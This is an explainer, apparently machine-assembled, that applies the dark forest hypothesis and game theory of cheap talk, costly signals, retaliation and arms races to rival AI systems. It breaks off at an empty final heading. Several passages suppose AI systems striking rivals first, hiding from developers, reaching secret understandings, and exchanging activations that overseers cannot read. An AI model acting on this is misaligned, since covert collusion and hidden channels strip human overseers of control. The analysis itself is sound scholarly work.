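# Communication, cheap talk and costly signals between rival AI systems

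## What is the no-communication premise, and why does it lead to fear?

The dark forest hypothesis is one of many answers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a universe with so many planets shows no sign of other civilisations. According to the hypothesis, civilisations are common but stay silent, because one that reveals itself risks being destroyed by another that cannot be sure of its intentions. The name comes from a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, in which a character compares the universe to a forest of armed hunters who shoot whatever they find. Writers have since applied the idea to relations between states, the internet (Konior, 2026) and artificial intelligence.

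The reasoning depends on the no-communication premise, which is the assumption that the parties cannot exchange timely, understood and believable messages about their intentions. Rival AI systems are AI agents with different developers or operators, each able to harm the other and unsure of the other's aims. They seem to violate the premise because they share human languages and can exchange messages in milliseconds. Whether this removes the fear or only the delay depends on which part of the premise produces the fear.

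### Liu's axioms and the chain of suspicion

At the start of the novel *The Dark Forest* (Liu, 2015, Prologue), Ye Wenjie, a retired astrophysicist, suggests that a younger man, Luo Ji, establish a science of "cosmic sociology". She gives it two axioms, that survival is the primary need of civilisation and that civilisation keeps growing while the total matter in the universe stays constant. She adds that the theory needs two concepts, "chains of suspicion" and "the technological explosion", but leaves without explaining either.

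The explanation comes much later in the book. A chain of suspicion begins when one civilisation cannot tell whether another is peaceful. Even if the other is peaceful, it may attack out of fear, because it cannot tell whether the first one is. Each side knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Luo Ji concludes that the chain pushes both benevolent and malicious civilisations to eliminate whoever they meet. The technological explosion makes it unsafe to leave even weak neighbours alone, because a weak civilisation may leap ahead before the next message arrives. Strategists knew the core of this argument long before the novel. In 1960, Thomas Schelling wrote of "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack" between nuclear powers.

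Liu has said that the argument does not cover parties that are close together and alike. In an interview with Blair (2017), *A message from author*, he said that the dark forest applies to beings on different stars and not between humans, and he called the contrary reading his readers' biggest misunderstanding of the book. He argued that humans, as one species, are more likely to understand each other and can discuss what they do not understand. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) draws on earlier work and likewise traces the suspicion to the difficulty of communication between species and the physical distance between planetary systems.

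The plot of Liu's novel proves nothing about the real world, but it is less comforting than the interview, because the fear in it does not require distance or alien biology. After an alien probe destroys Earth's fleet, a handful of human warships escape into deep space, where they destroy one another for scarce supplies. Luo Ji counts this as an instance of his theory, even though the crews are human and can talk to each other.

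### Channel, understanding and belief

The no-communication premise could hold for any of three reasons. The parties may lack a timely channel, so any answer arrives too late to matter. They may lack shared understanding, so the receiver cannot interpret a message that arrives in time. Or they may lack believable content, so a message the receiver understands gives it no reason to think the sender is peaceful, because a hostile sender would have sent the same words.

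Liu's prologue illustrates the last case. A man in contact with the aliens tells them the story of a wolf that eats a grandmother, puts on her clothes and asks the children through the door to let her in. The children have a channel and understand every word, but they cannot tell a grandmother's request from a wolf's. The aliens cannot follow the story. Their thoughts are visible to everyone around them, so they take it as obvious that a wolf that communicated would have revealed its intentions.

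Game theory has a settled vocabulary for these situations.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | What a party privately is, which the other side cannot observe | Peaceful or hostile |
| Cheap talk | Messages that cost nothing to send, bind no one and that nobody can check | The wolf's "I'm your grandmother" |
| Costly signal | An act that informs because a hostile party would find it too expensive to imitate | A state scraps the missiles it would need for an attack |
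| Credible commitment | A promise that its maker can no longer break, or no longer gain by breaking, in a way the other side can see | A buyer hands the price to a neutral third party before delivery |
| Equilibrium | A set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone | Everyone drives on the left |
| Babbling equilibrium | A stable outcome in which receivers ignore messages, which therefore carry no information | Every seller calls his used car reliable, and no buyer listens |
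| Prisoner's dilemma | A game in which attack pays each side more whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint | Two shops each gain by undercutting the other, and both end up poorer |
| Stag hunt | A game in which restraint is best if the other side restrains itself, and attack is best if the other attacks | Two hunters can catch a stag only together; each will chase a hare if he expects the other to |
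| Risk-dominant | Said of the action that is the better reply when the other side is equally likely to do either thing | The hare, for a hunter who would starve waiting alone for the stag |

How much communication could achieve depends on whether the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint does not help even if the other side believes it completely, because the best reply to restraint is still to attack. In a stag hunt, the best reply to restraint is restraint, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

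Naudé writes that the dark forest closely resembles a prisoner's dilemma, and that striking first is the dominant strategy. That conclusion follows from the payoffs in his game. A civilisation that destroys the other earns a reward, the value of averting some future hostile act, while mutual inaction earns zero. Attacking is therefore better than doing nothing, even against a neighbour that would never have attacked. If destruction brought no gain beyond one's own safety, attacking such a neighbour would have no advantage over leaving it alone.

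### When striking beats waiting

The most careful derivation of the argument is Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* (2026), an essay on a personal website. It has not been peer reviewed, although *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), a paper on the same game, cites it. Ou wrote the main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The check guarantees that the theorems follow from the assumptions, but as Ou points out, it cannot show that the assumptions describe any real universe.

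Ou begins by showing that Liu's two axioms are not enough. Civilisations that put survival first and compete for finite matter can still live in peace if they can verify each other's intentions, if some authority enforces their agreements, if defence reliably beats attack, or if they interact quickly and often. To get the dark forest, Ou adds five structural conditions:

- *Anarchy.* No authority above the parties can punish a broken agreement.
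- *Unverifiable intentions.* No message changes the probability that its sender is hostile, because peaceful and hostile parties can send identical messages.
- *Light-speed lag.* Messages take so long that news is stale on arrival and repeated dealings are too slow to build trust.
- *Technological explosion.* A party's capability can jump within the time that one exchange of messages takes.
- *First-strike advantage.* Under some circumstances, striking first raises the attacker's chance of survival.

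Light-speed lag leaves the two civilisations without a channel, and because intentions cannot be verified, neither has reason to believe what the other says. None of the five conditions requires that they fail to understand each other, so a shared language would make no difference to this version of the argument.

Suppose now that two parties have found each other. Let *q* be the probability that a strike succeeds, the same for both, and let *r* be the probability that the other side strikes. "Fear" in this model means nothing more than the number *r*, so the argument needs no emotions and applies to anything that acts on estimates. A party that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds, with probability *rq*. A party that strikes first dies only if its own strike fails and the return strike succeeds, with probability (1 − *q*)*q*. Striking is therefore safer when *r* is greater than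 1 − *q*. With a cost *K* for launching a strike and a loss *M* from extinction, the exact threshold is

*r*\* = 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

Under the formula, fear justifies attack only above a threshold, even when extinction is at stake, though people often assume that any fear is enough. A larger *M* shrinks the last term, but the threshold never falls below 1 − *q*, because a failed attack exposes the attacker to a return strike, which may itself end in extinction.

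Take strikes that succeed 70% of the time (*q* = 0.7) and a 10% share of hostile parties, who strike regardless. Leave out the cost of striking. The threshold is then 0.3. What a peaceful party should do depends on what it expects other peaceful parties to do:

| Expected behaviour of peaceful parties | Chance that the other side strikes | Risk of death from waiting | Risk of death from striking first |
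|---|---|---|---|
| None strikes | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Half strike | 0.55 | 0.385 | 0.21 |
| All strike | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

If peaceful parties restrain themselves, the chance of being struck is 0.1, below the threshold of 0.3, and waiting is three times safer than attacking. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, but the bottom row shows that mutual attack is one too, so this is a stag hunt and not a prisoner's dilemma. The middle row is the test for risk dominance, and striking passes it. In general, when extinction is very bad compared with what a party loses by striking, striking is risk-dominant if *q* exceeds half the share of non-hostile parties. Here *q* is 0.7, well above the required 0.45.

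Once a peaceful party expects more than about 22% of its peaceful counterparts to strike, it does better to strike too. A believable message would have to lower that expectation, and it could do so without changing anyone's type.

Risk dominance predicts which equilibrium parties reach when they cannot coordinate. For this game, Ou proves a version of a 1993 result by Carlsson and van Damme. If each side observes the odds of a successful strike with a small error, both play the risk-dominant action, although both would be better off if both showed restraint.

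The 0.21 in the last column never changes because the model rests on the strong assumption that a first strike lands before any strike from the other side. If both strikes were launched before either landed, the attacker would face the same 70% risk as a party that had waited, so striking would give no protection. The case for attack in this model therefore depends on disarming the other side in time, and it weakens wherever a rival can still retaliate.

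Hiding follows from much weaker assumptions. Ou finds that silence beats broadcasting whenever some parties are hostile, broadcasting makes detection more likely, and the loss from extinction is large enough. This holds whether or not strikes usually succeed, and however nervous the peaceful parties are. If strikes usually fail, though, restraint becomes the safer choice once two parties have met.

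### Why suspicion does not have to end in certainty

An earlier version of Ou's essay claimed that the novel's chain of suspicion must run to its end, but Ou withdrew that claim in a revision of 27 September 2026. The argument was that if the other side might be hostile, it might also strike from fear, or from fear of that fear, and each possibility adds to the total chance of a strike. If 10% are hostile, and at each step the peaceful 90% strike with a probability equal to the current level of fear, that level rises from 10% to 19%, then 27%, and eventually 100%. Under this assumption, any starting value above zero leads to 100%.

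The mistake is to assume that fear turns into attacks one for one. A peaceful party strikes if its fear crosses its threshold and otherwise does nothing. If all peaceful parties have the threshold of 0.3 from the example, a fear of 0.1 leads none of them to strike. Nobody then has reason to fear a strike made out of fear, so the chain stops at 10%, where it started. If the hostile share were 35%, every peaceful party would strike, and the chance of attack would jump to 100% in one step.

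The regress can stop partway if parties have different thresholds for striking. Suppose a fifth of the peaceful parties would strike at any fear above 5%, and the rest only above 30%. The first group raises the chance of being struck to 28%, so the rest hold back. If the first group were a quarter instead, the chance would pass 30% and everyone would strike. The outcome therefore depends on how the thresholds are distributed, which neither Liu's axioms nor the five conditions specify.

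Technological explosion raises the base fear, because Ou counts both the share of parties that are hostile and the chance that a harmless one becomes a lethal threat before anyone can check on it. In the example, a one-in-four chance of that would raise the base fear from 10% to 32.5%, past the threshold. This assumes that a party able to destroy its rival will also be willing to. Ou concedes that the assumption is one interpretation of technological explosion and does not follow from it.

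In one of Ou's simulations, a hundred civilisations inherited the habit of striking or not striking from earlier survivors, with the same 10% hostile share and 70% success rate. Striking fell to at most 2% of civilisations in all twelve runs, though it should have thrived if risk dominance alone determined the outcome. It declined because a civilisation usually found others that had not yet found it, so attacking them removed no threat and exposed the attacker.

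In a second simulation, civilisations grow at different speeds and use an extended version of the threshold formula to decide whether to strike. Non-hostile civilisations attacked 68% of the neighbours they found that were at least five times smaller than themselves, and 1% of their equals. Removing the hostile civilisations from the simulation barely changed the overall rate of attack. The figures depend on Ou's settings, above all on the assumption that an attacker loses very little by striking. When Ou raised that loss a hundredfold, to 5% of the loss from extinction, first strikes nearly vanished. Ou acknowledges that the figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a wide gap in capability can be more dangerous than doubt about intentions.

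### AI systems in the forest

Little has been written applying this idea to AI, and what exists is speculative and reaches opposite conclusions. *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, 2025), a blog post about artificial superintelligences, presents the idea as somewhat reassuring. A superintelligence might rightly conclude that rivals would attack it if it revealed itself, so it would "stay dark", which the post takes to mean not accumulating too many resources. Fear of other machines would restrain each one, much as mutually assured destruction restrained the nuclear powers.

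In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, the pseudonymous author A. Nobody considers war between artificial general intelligences (AGIs) almost certain and expects it to be a single silent strike that human researchers would mistake for a technical failure. A. Nobody argues that agreements cannot last because any party could betray them, and that even if 99% of the systems preferred to cooperate, one rogue would force all the others to attack first.

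Ou's threshold can be used to check that last step. If one system in a hundred is hostile, restraint remains an equilibrium unless strikes succeed more than 99% of the time. A. Nobody in effect assumes that they do, since the attacker in the essay waits until it has located every backup of its target. But A. Nobody also concedes that hidden copies might survive, in which case success is no longer certain. Striking is still a serious worry, because even with so few hostile systems it becomes risk-dominant once it works about half the time. But risk dominance bears on which of two equilibria the systems would settle into, and communication could affect that.

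Naudé writes about alien AI and recommends, among other things, that humanity speed up its own AI development as a precaution. His players live light years apart, so the no-communication premise at least fits them. The two essays about AI on Earth use the dark forest argument without that distance. A. Nobody replaces the distance with an argument about betrayal, which concerns whether the systems would believe each other. The Continuations post does not discuss messages between the systems. Neither essay offers evidence about how AI systems behave.

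Writers who use the dark forest differ on who the players are. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a piece applying it to Beijing and Washington, where the players are governments. Companies that build AI are another kind of player, but two companies in the same country are subject to its courts, so the condition of anarchy does not hold between them. For Continuations and A. Nobody, the players are the AI systems themselves, acting on aims that may differ from those of the people who run them.

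The same message can mean different things depending on whether a government, a developer or an AI system sends it. Two governments might sign a sincere treaty while the systems in their data centres remain a danger to each other. Two systems might also reach an understanding that neither government knows about or would accept. A developer's assurance that its system is peaceful is evidence about the developer, but it is evidence about the system only as far as the developer understands and controls it.

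## Do a shared language and a fast channel remove the premise?

AI systems on Earth can exchange messages quickly and, for the most part, understand them, but they still lack a reason to believe them. A faster connection or a richer vocabulary doesn't provide that reason by itself.

Writing about first contact in 2018, Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis argued that the lack of communication "may lead players into a Hobbesian Trap", in which two parties attack because each fears that the other will. *First Attack, Final Offensive* compares this with a 2024 paper by Jebari and Andrea Asker, which holds that the trap would not arise if both parties assumed that the other was unlikely to attack. On that account, communication helps only if it leads both parties to make that assumption.

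*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction among the things that can go wrong when AI agents interact. It lists constraints on communication as one problem, deception as another, and the difficulty of making credible commitments as a separate risk factor. A faster connection would directly ease only the first. Speed and a common language also change the rivals' situation in other ways, and the largest change concerns retaliation.

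### What speed buys

If a victim can answer an attack quickly, the attacker has little time to enjoy the proceeds. *Dark Forest Theory* includes a simple version of this argument. Two rivals meet again and again, and each follows a rule of permanent retaliation: it shows restraint until the other strikes, and from then on it strikes in every round. Let *w* be what each side gets per round from mutual restraint, *g* what it gets from striking a restrained rival, and *p* what it gets from mutual striking, with *p* < *w* < *g*. The discount factor *δ* is the value today of one unit of payoff that arrives a round later. Restraint is the best reply exactly when

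*δ* ≥ (*g* − *w*)/(*g* − *p*).

The right-hand side is the one-off gain from striking, divided by that gain plus the loss in each later round. With *w* = 3, *g* = 5 and *p* = 1, it equals 0.5. At that value, holding back in every round is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, while striking is worth 5 at once and then 0.5 + 0.25 and so on. Both add up to 6. A party that cares more than this about the future does better to hold back.

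Delay enters because a round cannot be shorter than the time it takes to learn of a strike and answer it. If *r* is the yearly discount rate and *τ* the round-trip delay in years, the discount factor is *e*^(−*rτ*), and the condition becomes

*rτ* ≤ ln((*g* − *p*)/(*g* − *w*)).

In the example the right-hand side is about 0.69, so a discount rate of 5% a year allows a delay of about 14 years.

| Time before retaliation arrives | Discount factor at 5% a year | Does restraint pay? |
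|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds, between computers on opposite sides of the Earth | Just under 1 | Yes |
| One month, to trace a cyberattack to its author | 0.996 | Yes |
| 8.5 years, to the nearest star and back | 0.65 | Yes |
| 17 years, to Sirius and back | 0.42 | No |
| 200 years, to a star 100 light years away and back | 0.00005 | No |

Only a handful of stars lie within seven light years of the Sun, so distance makes the rule fail almost everywhere in the galaxy. Network delays are far too short to do the same. For AI systems, the delay that matters is usually the time a victim needs to notice an attack and work out who was behind it, and that would also have to last years to make a difference.

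A short horizon is a more realistic danger, because the condition depends on *r* as much as on *τ*. Ou points out that a civilisation with a long enough horizon can partly escape the effect of distance, but AI systems may have short horizons. Suppose there is a 50% chance each year that a system's developer will retire it, and the system doesn't care what happens afterwards. Its effective discount rate is then about 74% a year. The longest delay at which restraint is still the better choice falls from 14 years to about 11 months, so an attack that went unnoticed for a year would be worth making.

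Retaliation also changes the kind of game the rivals are playing. If a restrained party gets 0 when the other strikes, each round on its own is a prisoner's dilemma. When both sides can retaliate quickly, restraint becomes the best reply to a rival that follows the retaliation rule, and the choice between following that rule and always striking is a stag hunt.

Speed does not guarantee peace, because two rivals that always strike are still in equilibrium, but it does make peace the safer choice. With these payoffs, the retaliation rule is risk-dominant over constant striking once the discount factor exceeds 0.6, and on Earth the discount factor is usually close to 1. A party that tries restraint against an attacker does badly for one round and then fights back, while a party that attacks a willing partner loses every peaceful round that would have followed.

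### When the victim cannot answer

This argument requires a victim that survives and can hit back. The strike model in the same essay, which supplied the threshold for attack, doesn't guarantee this, because a target returns fire only if the first strike fails. The two models can be combined by letting *q* be the chance that a strike destroys the rival for good. Suppose that a failed strike leads to permanent conflict, worth 1 per round, and a successful one leaves the attacker with 3 per round, the same as in peace. Restraint then requires a discount factor of at least 1/(2 − *q*). This minimum rises from 0.5 if strikes never succeed to 0.67 if half of them do and 0.91 if nine in ten do. If strikes always succeed, the minimum is 1, which no discount factor reaches, so the argument fails at any speed.

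The attacker might also gain from the victim's disappearance, for instance by taking over its computers. If that raised the attacker's income to 4 per round, the argument would already fail once two in three strikes succeeded. Fast communication is therefore most useful to rivals that can survive a first strike. A system with working copies beyond its rival's reach may survive one, but a system that runs in a single data centre may not. Attacks can also travel over the same fast networks as messages, which leaves less time to move copies to safety.

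A third party might respond to the strike. *First Attack, Final Offensive* assumes that no agent can be sure it knows of every agent nearby, and names open networks of autonomous agents as one place where this matters. In one of its examples, an agent faces a rival that will attack it in each of the next six steps. If no third party interferes, the agent does better to strike. If unseen third parties could respond by the next step, striking is better whatever else the agent believes about them only if the chance that any of them acts is at most 40%. If no response could arrive before the fifth step, the limit is 77%.

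Quick responses thus weaken any argument for striking first that ignores third parties. They also weaken the argument for restraint, because an unseen party might attack an agent that did nothing, or help one that struck. The paper recommends no course of action.

### What a long conversation adds

Besides answering sooner, AI systems can say far more to each other than two civilisations that exchange a signal every few decades. They can ask each other thousands of questions and hand over whole archives. How much this helps a receiver judge whether the sender is peaceful depends on what the texts are, because peaceful and hostile senders may be equally likely to send them. The receiver starts with some odds that the sender is peaceful. For each text, it should multiply those odds by the chance that a peaceful sender would have sent it, divided by the chance that a hostile one would have.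 If the two chances are equal, the odds do not change, however long the text is.

Small differences still add up. Suppose a hostile system lies well but not perfectly, so that each answer it gives is 1% more likely to come from a peaceful system than from a hostile one. One such answer is very weak evidence, but a thousand independent ones would multiply the odds that the system is peaceful by about 21,000. Interrogators rely on this when they ask a suspect for the same story from many angles, because a liar has to keep each answer consistent with all the others and with whatever the questioner can look up. But a system that can answer a thousand questions in a minute can probably rehearse them too, and if a hostile system can predict what a peaceful one would say, it can give the same answers, which then provide no evidence either way.

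Cheap talk over many rounds can achieve more than a single message, even when neither side makes a mistake. Aumann and Hart (2003) proved this in *Long Cheap Talk*, including for cases where only one side has private information.

The method alternates between partial disclosure and a kind of coin toss. At a disclosure step, the informed side sends a message that reveals something about its type. It will choose at random between two messages only if it expects to do equally well with either, which limits how much it can reveal at once. For the toss, each side names 1 or 2 at the same moment, and the conversation continues one way if the numbers match and another way if they differ. If either side chooses at random with equal odds, the toss is fair, so neither can rig it. The toss reveals nothing, but it changes what the informed side can expect from the rest of the conversation, so a disclosure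 that would not have worked at the start may work afterwards.

The survey by Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, includes a standard example that shows how much the extra rounds are worth. A sender knows a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to pick an action equal to that number, while the sender would like the action to be higher by a fixed bias. One might think of a system that knows how many chips it needs and a rival that decides how many to concede. The larger the bias, the less the receiver can believe:

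- Above a bias of 0.25, a single message conveys nothing.
- Two rounds of disclosure with a toss between them can still convey something up to a bias of about 0.35.
- From 0.5 upwards, even a reliable mediator who takes the sender's report and advises the receiver cannot help.

In one class of conversations, when the bias is between 0.125 and 0.35, each additional round improves the best achievable result, no matter how many rounds came before.

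Rivals that fear an attack have a harder problem than the two in the example. There, senders with different numbers want different actions, so each has some reason to set itself apart. Peaceful and hostile systems may want the same action, which is for the receiver to lower its guard. Forges reports a theorem by Lipnowski and Ravid for senders whose wishes do not depend on their type. Extra rounds of talk cannot raise the best payoff such a sender can get, though they can make the receiver better off. A peaceful system therefore cannot expect a longer exchange to get it a better result than one well-chosen message could.

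Vocabulary size matters more when both sides have private information, as two rival AI systems do. If only one side has private information, two possible messages are enough, provided the parties can use them repeatedly. Amitai (1996) proved in *Cheap-Talk with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* that when both sides have it, there are outcomes, for every number *n*, that the parties can reach only with at least *n* distinct messages. Human languages supply as many as anyone could need. But Amitai also notes that the parties can ignore the talk, so the babbling equilibrium survives however rich the language is.

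More participants can also help. According to Forges, four or more parties can achieve through plain conversation anything that a reliable mediator could achieve for them, while two parties talking alone sometimes cannot. Two rival systems with a private channel may therefore be worse off than the same two in a larger group.

A fast channel is most clearly useful when the other side can check the claims. Forges and Frédéric Koessler studied an informed party that can withhold facts but cannot fake them. In their leading example, every type of informed party does better by presenting its proof partway through a long conversation than by disclosing everything it intends to prove in a single message. Two AI systems could exchange logs, test results or even their source code, and examine them together much faster than human inspectors could. But a disclosure that the sender could have fabricated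 is still cheap talk, however large it is.

### Shared words and shared meaning

A language model can explain the story of the wolf, which the aliens in Liu's novel cannot follow. Even so, two systems that understand the same sentence, such as a promise not to attack, may disagree about what it rules out. *First Attack, Final Offensive* defines an attack as any attempt to remove another agent's capacity to do harm, and the means it lists include a warning that leads someone else to strike. On that definition, a system that reports a rival's misconduct to the rival's developer may be attacking the rival. A system with a narrower definition might sincerely promise not to attack, then file the report without expecting the rival to treat the promise as broken.

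A common training language does not settle such cases, and language models do not all interpret the same announcement the same way. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test their systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. This gives little assurance that systems from different developers will interpret the same words alike.

A fast channel is useful here. Two peaceful systems could quickly go through thousands of hypothetical cases and discuss whether each would count as an attack. Both want to be understood, so they have reason to answer truthfully. A hostile system might prefer vague wording that it could exploit later, and reluctance to go through the cases could be a sign of hostility. But a hostile system could also go through all the cases and still break the agreement.

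### Exchanging internal states

In some research from 2025 and 2026, language models exchange information without words. Before a model produces its next word, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. Developers can copy some of these activations into another model, which then continues its own computation with them. This can save the time spent writing and reading text, and it can preserve detail that the first model would lose by putting its results into words.

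Activations would be no more believable than statements, even though they come from inside the system and are not composed for an audience, because the sender still controls what it sends. A hostile developer could run a peaceful model alongside the one that makes the decisions and forward the peaceful model's activations. Running the second model would cost little compared with what a successful attack might bring. The receiver would then see the same numbers from a hostile sender as from a peaceful one, so they should not change its estimate of the odds that the sender is hostile.

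Sending activations faster doesn't help the receiver verify or interpret them. To learn anything about intentions, the receiver would need proof that the activations came from the system that would decide on a strike, and that nobody had altered that system since. It would also have to know how to recognize peaceful intentions in a list of numbers.

Exchanging activations may even make comprehension worse. Separately trained models do not represent information in the same way, so someone has to build a translator between them, and each side would have to trust whoever built it. Accepting a rival's activations is also risky because they act directly on the receiver's computation and are harder to screen than text.

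Human overseers would also find exchanged activations harder to read than text. Hammond and colleagues list steganography, hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones, as a form of collusion between AI agents. Models that exchanged activations would not need steganography to hide their messages from an overseer who could read only text.

The techniques suit models that work for the same operator and have no reason to deceive each other. Success at joint tasks is evidence about the techniques' speed and accuracy, but it is little help in predicting whether rivals would believe what they received.

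### The risk of the first message

Two systems cannot talk until at least one has made itself known. *Dark Forest Theory* gives an exact condition for staying hidden. Let *λ*<sub>R</sub> and *λ*<sub>H</sub> be the chances that others detect a party that reveals itself and one that hides, and let *ρ*<sub>D</sub> and *ρ*<sub>0</sub> be its risks of extinction once detected and while undetected. With *M* as the loss from extinction, *B* as the benefit of open contact and *C* as the cost of hiding, it is better to hide when

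(*λ*<sub>R</sub> − *λ*<sub>H</sub>)(*ρ*<sub>D</sub> − *ρ*<sub>0</sub>)*M* > *B* + *C*.

Suppose a secret system has a 10% chance of being found if it hides and a 90% chance if it speaks. Suppose also that it is safe unless found, and that being found carries a 7% risk of destruction, the figure for waiting among restrained parties in the earlier example. Speaking then adds 5.6 percentage points to its risk of destruction. The system should therefore stay silent, however good its channel, unless contact and no longer having to hide are together worth at least 5.6% of what it would lose by being destroyed.

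Once a developer has publicly launched a system, the two detection probabilities are about equal, so the left-hand side is close to zero and the system gains little by staying silent. The problem of the first message therefore mainly concerns secret government projects, unannounced models inside companies, and copies running without their developer's knowledge.

In Ou's simulation of civilisations that grow at different speeds, newcomers began by broadcasting because they had not yet seen anyone destroyed. In the median run, only 13% of them survived their first hundred steps. Others usually found and struck them before they had found anyone. When Ou fixed all capabilities at the same level, 87% survived. These illustrative numbers suggest that broadcasting is most dangerous for a party much weaker than its listeners.

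Exposure can occasionally protect an agent. In an example from *First Attack, Final Offensive*, an agent attacks another and so reveals itself to a weak attacker, whose attack succeeds one time in ten. A strong attacker, which can attack only once, then chooses a different target because the exposed agent may already be gone. On average, the exposed agent is alive at the start of 4.9 of the seven steps, against 2.0 if it had done nothing. The paper proves that collaboration can have the same effect. The example works only because the strong attacker has another target of almost equal value, so it shows that silence is not always safer, but not that such cases are common.

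On Earth, a system can also communicate without being located. *First Attack, Final Offensive* counts an agent as located only when another agent believes that attacking it might do damage, and a message sent through an anonymous relay need not reveal that much. A system could announce that it exists, and even negotiate, while concealing where it runs. But the listener cannot compare an anonymous message with the sender's past conduct. It also does not know whom to punish if the sender breaks its word, so it cannot apply the rule of permanent retaliation that made restraint worthwhile at network speeds.

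## When can a costless message between rivals be believed?

A costless message carries information when senders in different situations want the listener to do different things. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. All of them will claim to be good, so the firm learns nothing. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) describes an airline that can rely more on what applicants say. It has a well-paid job for a pilot and a badly paid one for a steward, and it asks applicants how many hours they have flown. Someone who has never flown has a good reason to tell the truth, because a successful lie would mean having to fly a plane without knowing how.

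When an AI system tells a rival it means no harm, the rival has little reason to believe it, because a hostile system would say the same. Economists have nevertheless found conditions under which talk between rivals can prevent an arms race, even though every rival, hostile or not, would like the other side to disarm.

### How far interests can diverge

Much of this theory goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which one contains the truth. The further the two sides' interests diverge, the fewer intervals the sender can use.

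The last section's example shows why. Let the sender's number be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the bias, the amount by which the sender wants the action to exceed it, be 1/20. Exact reports can't work, because if the receiver took them at face value, the sender would add 1/20 to every number. Vague reports can work, because the smallest possible exaggeration is then a jump to the next interval, which may overshoot what the sender wants. With this bias, the sender can use at most three messages:

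| True number | Message | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | "Low" | 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | "Medium" | 0.30 |
| 0.47 to 1 | "High" | 0.73 |

A sender whose number is 0.10 would like an action of 0.15. "Low" produces an action 0.08 below that and "medium" one 0.15 above it, so the sender truthfully says "low". Each interval must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.2, to keep senders honest at the boundaries. A fourth interval would not fit, because the widths would add up to at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. With a bias of 1/4 or more, even two intervals would not fit, so a single message conveys nothing.

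However large or small the sender's bias, there is a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender chooses messages at random and the receiver ignores them. The sender has no reason to prefer one message to another if all are ignored, and the receiver is right to ignore messages chosen at random, so neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The theory can therefore show that costless messages may be informative, but not that they must be.

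Crawford and Sobel's result does not carry over directly to rivals who fear an attack, partly because peaceful and hostile systems may want the same thing from the receiver, as the last section explained. Another reason is that only the receiver acts in their model, whereas two rivals both act, and each may care about matching what the other does.

### A promise that every type would make

In a stag hunt, talk looks as if it should be easy, since both sides do best if both hold back. Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, objected with a version in which each side receives the following payoffs:

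| | The other side holds back | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 9 | 0 |
| Attack | 8 | 7 |

Holding back is risky here, because a side does better by holding back only if it is more than 87.5% sure that the other will too. Suppose the two sides promise each other restraint, but one doubts the other too much to keep its promise and plans to attack. It will get 8 if the other holds back and 7 if the other attacks, so it still wants the other to hold back, and it will make the same promise as a side that means it. Aumann concluded that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". The argument depends on the difference between 8 and 7, because an attacker that got 7 whatever the other side did would have nothing to gain by lying.

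Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin replied in 1996. According to *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, an experimental test of Aumann's conjecture, they agreed with the logic but suspected that talk would lead to restraint anyway. The payoffs partly support their suspicion. A side that expects the other to believe its promise gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. Lying therefore makes sense only for a side that thinks its promise might work but is less than 87.5% sure that it will.

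Aumann's players at least know that they both prefer mutual restraint. Rival AI systems would not know this about each other, and some might want to attack no matter what the other side did.

### How a few aggressors can start an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, add such aggressors to the stag hunt. Two sides decide at the same moment whether to acquire new weapons. Arming costs a side *c*, which is its type and which the other side can't observe. A side that arms alone gains *μ*, and a side that faces an armed rival without weapons of its own loses *d*:

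| | The other side arms | The other side does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −*c* | *μ* − *c* |
| Do not arm | −*d* | 0 |

The loss *d* is larger than any possible cost, so the best reply to arming is always to arm. A side whose cost is below *μ* arms whatever the other does. For every other type, the best reply to restraint is restraint. If *p* is the chance that the other side arms, a side does better to arm when

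*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

Take *d* = 10 and *μ* = 0.05, and let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 5. Then 1% of types always arm. With *p* at 1%, the right-hand side is 0.15, so the 3% of types with costs below 0.15 arm. But if 3% arm, the right-hand side rises to 0.35, and 7% arm. The share then climbs to 15%, 31%, 62% and finally 100%. A side with a cost of 4 did not want to arm, and its rival almost certainly did not either, but both arm.

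In the first section, suspicion stopped spreading at 10% because all peaceful parties had the same threshold. Here the thresholds differ, and each level of fear pushes another type into arming. Baliga and Sjöström give the exact condition under which nothing stops this spread. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of types whose cost is at most *c*. If *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however rare the committed aggressors are. In the example, *F*(*c*)*d* is always twice *c*. The condition would fail if nobody apart from the 1% had a cost below 1, because fear of that 1% would not push anyone else into arming.

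The contagion also requires each side to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knows that one side's cost is more than 0.15, there is an equilibrium in which that side holds back, and so does every type of opponent except the 1% that always arm. So if even one system's aims could actually be observed by its rival, that might be enough to stop the contagion.

### How talk can stop it

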